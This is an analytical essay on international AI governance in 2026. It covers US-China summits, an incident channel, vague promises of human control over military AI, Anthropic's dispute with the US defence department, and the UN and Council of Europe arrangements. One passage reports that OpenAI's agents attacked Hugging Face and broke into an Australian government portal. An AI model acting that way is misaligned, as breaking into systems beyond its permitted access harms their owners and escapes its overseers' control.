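The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have given ten members of the European Union almost free access to American chips and capped purchases by the other 17. The European Commission objected that the whole Union should be able to buy them without limits. The rule would have divided Europe's single market, and no European had a vote on it. After the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace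 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He was talking about their attitude to international courts, but the same complaint would apply to an AI agreement that two of them wrote for everybody.

India has an older grievance about the special status that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear powers. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep the strongest models but stopped other countries from catching up would look very similar to India. The Diffusion Rule put India in the same capped group as Poland and Portugal.

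India wants international cooperation on safety but prefers a flexible approach that adapts to local needs, The Daily Jagran reports. It mainly lacks access to advanced technology and powerful models, and strict common rules might make these scarcer, so a country that complains about being left out isn't necessarily asking for more regulation.

How much the complaint matters depends on what the two powers agree. If they limit only their own developers, they don't need India's permission, and Indians would be safer too. If they stop selling chips to countries that don't join, they are governing those countries, which then have a strong claim to a say. Europe is in a weak position to make this complaint, though, because an Indian developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to obey the AI Act, which India also had no vote on.

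Japan has tried to write rules that governments could accept without giving anything up. During its presidency of the G7 in 2023 it began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code for companies that develop advanced AI. The code, which is not legally binding, asks them to test their models, reduce the risks, protect the model weights and report what they find. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish their answers to a common questionnaire through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 20 organisations did so in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Japanese companies. The questionnaire makes their practices easier to compare, but nobody inspects the answers.

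Russia supports UN leadership in principle, and joined India, China and the other BRICS countries in a statement saying so in July 2025. It is much less keen on rules that would bind its army, and has repeatedly voted against General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. After the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Putin acknowledged that the leaders' joint declaration didn't set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, The Korea Times reported.

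### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The record between the United States and China contains both written texts and officials' accounts of conversations. The written texts matter more, because the other side can later deny a conversation or remember it differently.

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments recorded this in separate but matching written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was not a treaty and included no way to verify compliance. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard.

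Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that the talks had covered guardrails for AI and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Next Web. But the White House left AI out of its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which mentions 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef facilities. On 19 May Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, in a statement published as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had already said this publicly, and at that point the agreement rested on the two officials' statements to journalists.

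Observers disagreed about how much this was worth. CFR thought the new trade and investment boards were a way to manage the relationship but left the hardest questions, such as AI, advanced chips and military technology, "outside the room". A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, counted the start of institution-building among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

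The September summit in Washington produced the most substantial text so far. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November. The two countries "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China confirmed the channel and that both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that foreign minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together.

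Even so, the two sides described one small point differently. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). If the two governments could give different accounts of a name within a day, they could do the same with a more important term, such as "incident".

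Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel between Washington and Beijing, or what each side would tell the other. The channel might not have covered two accidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company, so Washington might have seen no reason to call Beijing. OpenAI's agents also broke into a government portal in Australia, which is outside the agreement. The channel could still be valuable if an American agent got into a Chinese power grid, because a quick call might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. But Washington can pass on only what the companies tell it, and it would have to be willing to admit the mistake.

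Trump didn't treat the September agreement as a step towards slowing down. CBS News quoted him as saying the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November, before that month's meeting in Shenzhen, that the two governments expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". If they share testing methods, the result will be close to a narrow agreement that sets no limits.

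The published result was more limited. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi asked for better communication about AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not define them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the American side had not yet published its account and that there had been no major breakthrough.

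The G20 summit in Miami hasn't changed this, because it doesn't take place until 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead the Russian delegation. The G20 can't compel its members to act, and the United States, as host, has asked them not to create new AI bodies. Canada wants more attention to public trust and safety. Sources had already told Patrick in July that Washington was hollowing out the agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

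Any news on AI from Miami is therefore more likely to come from Trump and Xi than from the G20, though even they may have other priorities. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" before the summit. The US-China trade truce also runs out in January.

### The promise about military AI

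On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. In the Chinese account, Xi's words about human control could cover weapons, but they don't mention them.

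Bessent also described the agreement in several ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says in one sentence that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI and that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

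The first rule would require a person to take part every time a drone picked a target. Under the last, a general could approve an offensive on Monday and let thousands of drones choose their own targets until Friday. Neither government has explained what makes an operation "major", or whether shooting down an incoming missile would count. Ships already have defensive guns that can fire automatically, because a missile can arrive before a sailor can react.

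"Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe a person who studies the evidence for an hour or one who presses a button whenever the machine suggests it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving a target that an AI system had suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the report, but an officer who approved a target that quickly would still satisfy a promise that a human be involved.

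Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. Waiting for a person to decide slows an army down, so in a conventional battle it might well gain by removing the human while its opponent still waited for one. The promise about nuclear weapons was easier to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, even if it could be sure the other side had handed that decision to a machine.

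Compliance would also be very hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't may be the same machine with different software. An army could pass an inspection in peacetime, then install an update that removes the need for permission when a war starts.

Other attempts to set common rules for military AI have gone badly. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that arranged talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China and India abstained. The United States voted in favour but opposed a similar resolution a year later. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain on military AI signed a voluntary declaration. The United States and China declined. The Korea Times's account of the Shenzhen summit mentions no passage on AI in the declaration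 by Trump, Xi and Putin, although the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration would have been an obvious place for Russia to accept the promise about human control that Biden and Xi made in 2024.

### Why a company's rules can't bind an army

If governments won't limit military AI, the companies that supply it might do so through their contracts and licences, as several have, but these limits can be hard to enforce. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama model, although its licence prohibited military use. Meta had published the model, so the researchers already had the weights, and Meta had no realistic way to enforce its licence in China.

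Anthropic had much more control over Claude, which it hadn't published. The US defence department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic accepted most military uses, but it did not allow Claude to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. The department wanted permission for any lawful use. Its officials said they had no plans for either excluded use, but that what was allowed was a matter for the law and the armed forces, not a supplier.

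They gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February 2026. Amodei refused the day before. He thought today's models weren't reliable enough to operate autonomous weapons, though he didn't argue that such weapons were always wrong. He offered to help make the models more reliable.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the defence department to replace them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally used for suppliers connected to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said the agreement protected similar limits, although it had accepted the department's wording about lawful purposes. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably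 retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation while it considered the case.

The dispute shows that a company can keep a limit even when doing so is expensive, which was in doubt after Anthropic weakened its safety policy that same month. But the limit does little to restrain an army, since the department found another supplier on the same day it lost the first. Even if every American company had refused, the department could have adapted a published model, as the Chinese researchers did with Llama. The government was also willing to punish a company for insisting on a rule that officials said they did not intend to break.

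The officials had a point about who should decide, since voters can remove a president who uses weapons recklessly but not the head of Anthropic. That is an argument for Congress to write the rule, though. The department's own policy is also looser than Anthropic's was. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean that a person approves each attack.

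Nine months after the dispute began, Bessent announced that Trump had promised Xi to keep people involved. The promise is consistent with what the department wanted in February, because Anthropic's rule applied to every fully autonomous weapon that used Claude, while Bessent's strongest examples concerned only "major" operations. The government had refused Anthropic's precise limit, but it accepted a vague one from China that it can interpret for itself.

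### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The forums with the most members have the weakest powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise research on AI without recommending policy. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all UN members, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, went further with a convention that opened for signature in September 2024. It legally requires countries that ratify it to ensure that their public authorities respect human rights and democracy when using AI. Each country may apply the convention's rules to private companies or address the risks in other ways. The signatories include the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and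 the United States, but not China or Russia. The United States hasn't ratified the convention, so it isn't yet bound. The convention excludes national defence and mostly exempts research on systems that aren't yet in use, so a developer could train a dangerous new model without violating it.

### The four parts of an agreement

The table compares the main arrangements so far with what an agreement would need in order to restrain developers.

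| Arrangement | Who takes part | Limits | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | None | None; each side decides what to report | None |
| Military promise that Bessent described, 2026 | United States and China | People involved in at least "major" operations | None announced | None announced |
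| Hiroshima code | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary safety practices | Companies publish their own answers | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members, with experts on the panel | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Duties on human rights, excluding defence | Reports to the other members | None |

The participation column is the most encouraging. A short slowdown would need two countries, the United States and China, and their leaders met three times in 2026. For military AI, though, Russia's absence would matter immediately.

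The limits column contains almost nothing about building AI. The two limits between Washington and Beijing concern the use of weapons, and a company could train a model a hundred times as large as any today without breaching either. The two governments have discussed sharing tests and reporting accidents, but neither has publicly offered the other a cap on training or a waiting period between models. This makes it hard to judge how willing China is to accept restraint. Johnson and Bessent may be right that China would refuse, but so far no American president has asked.
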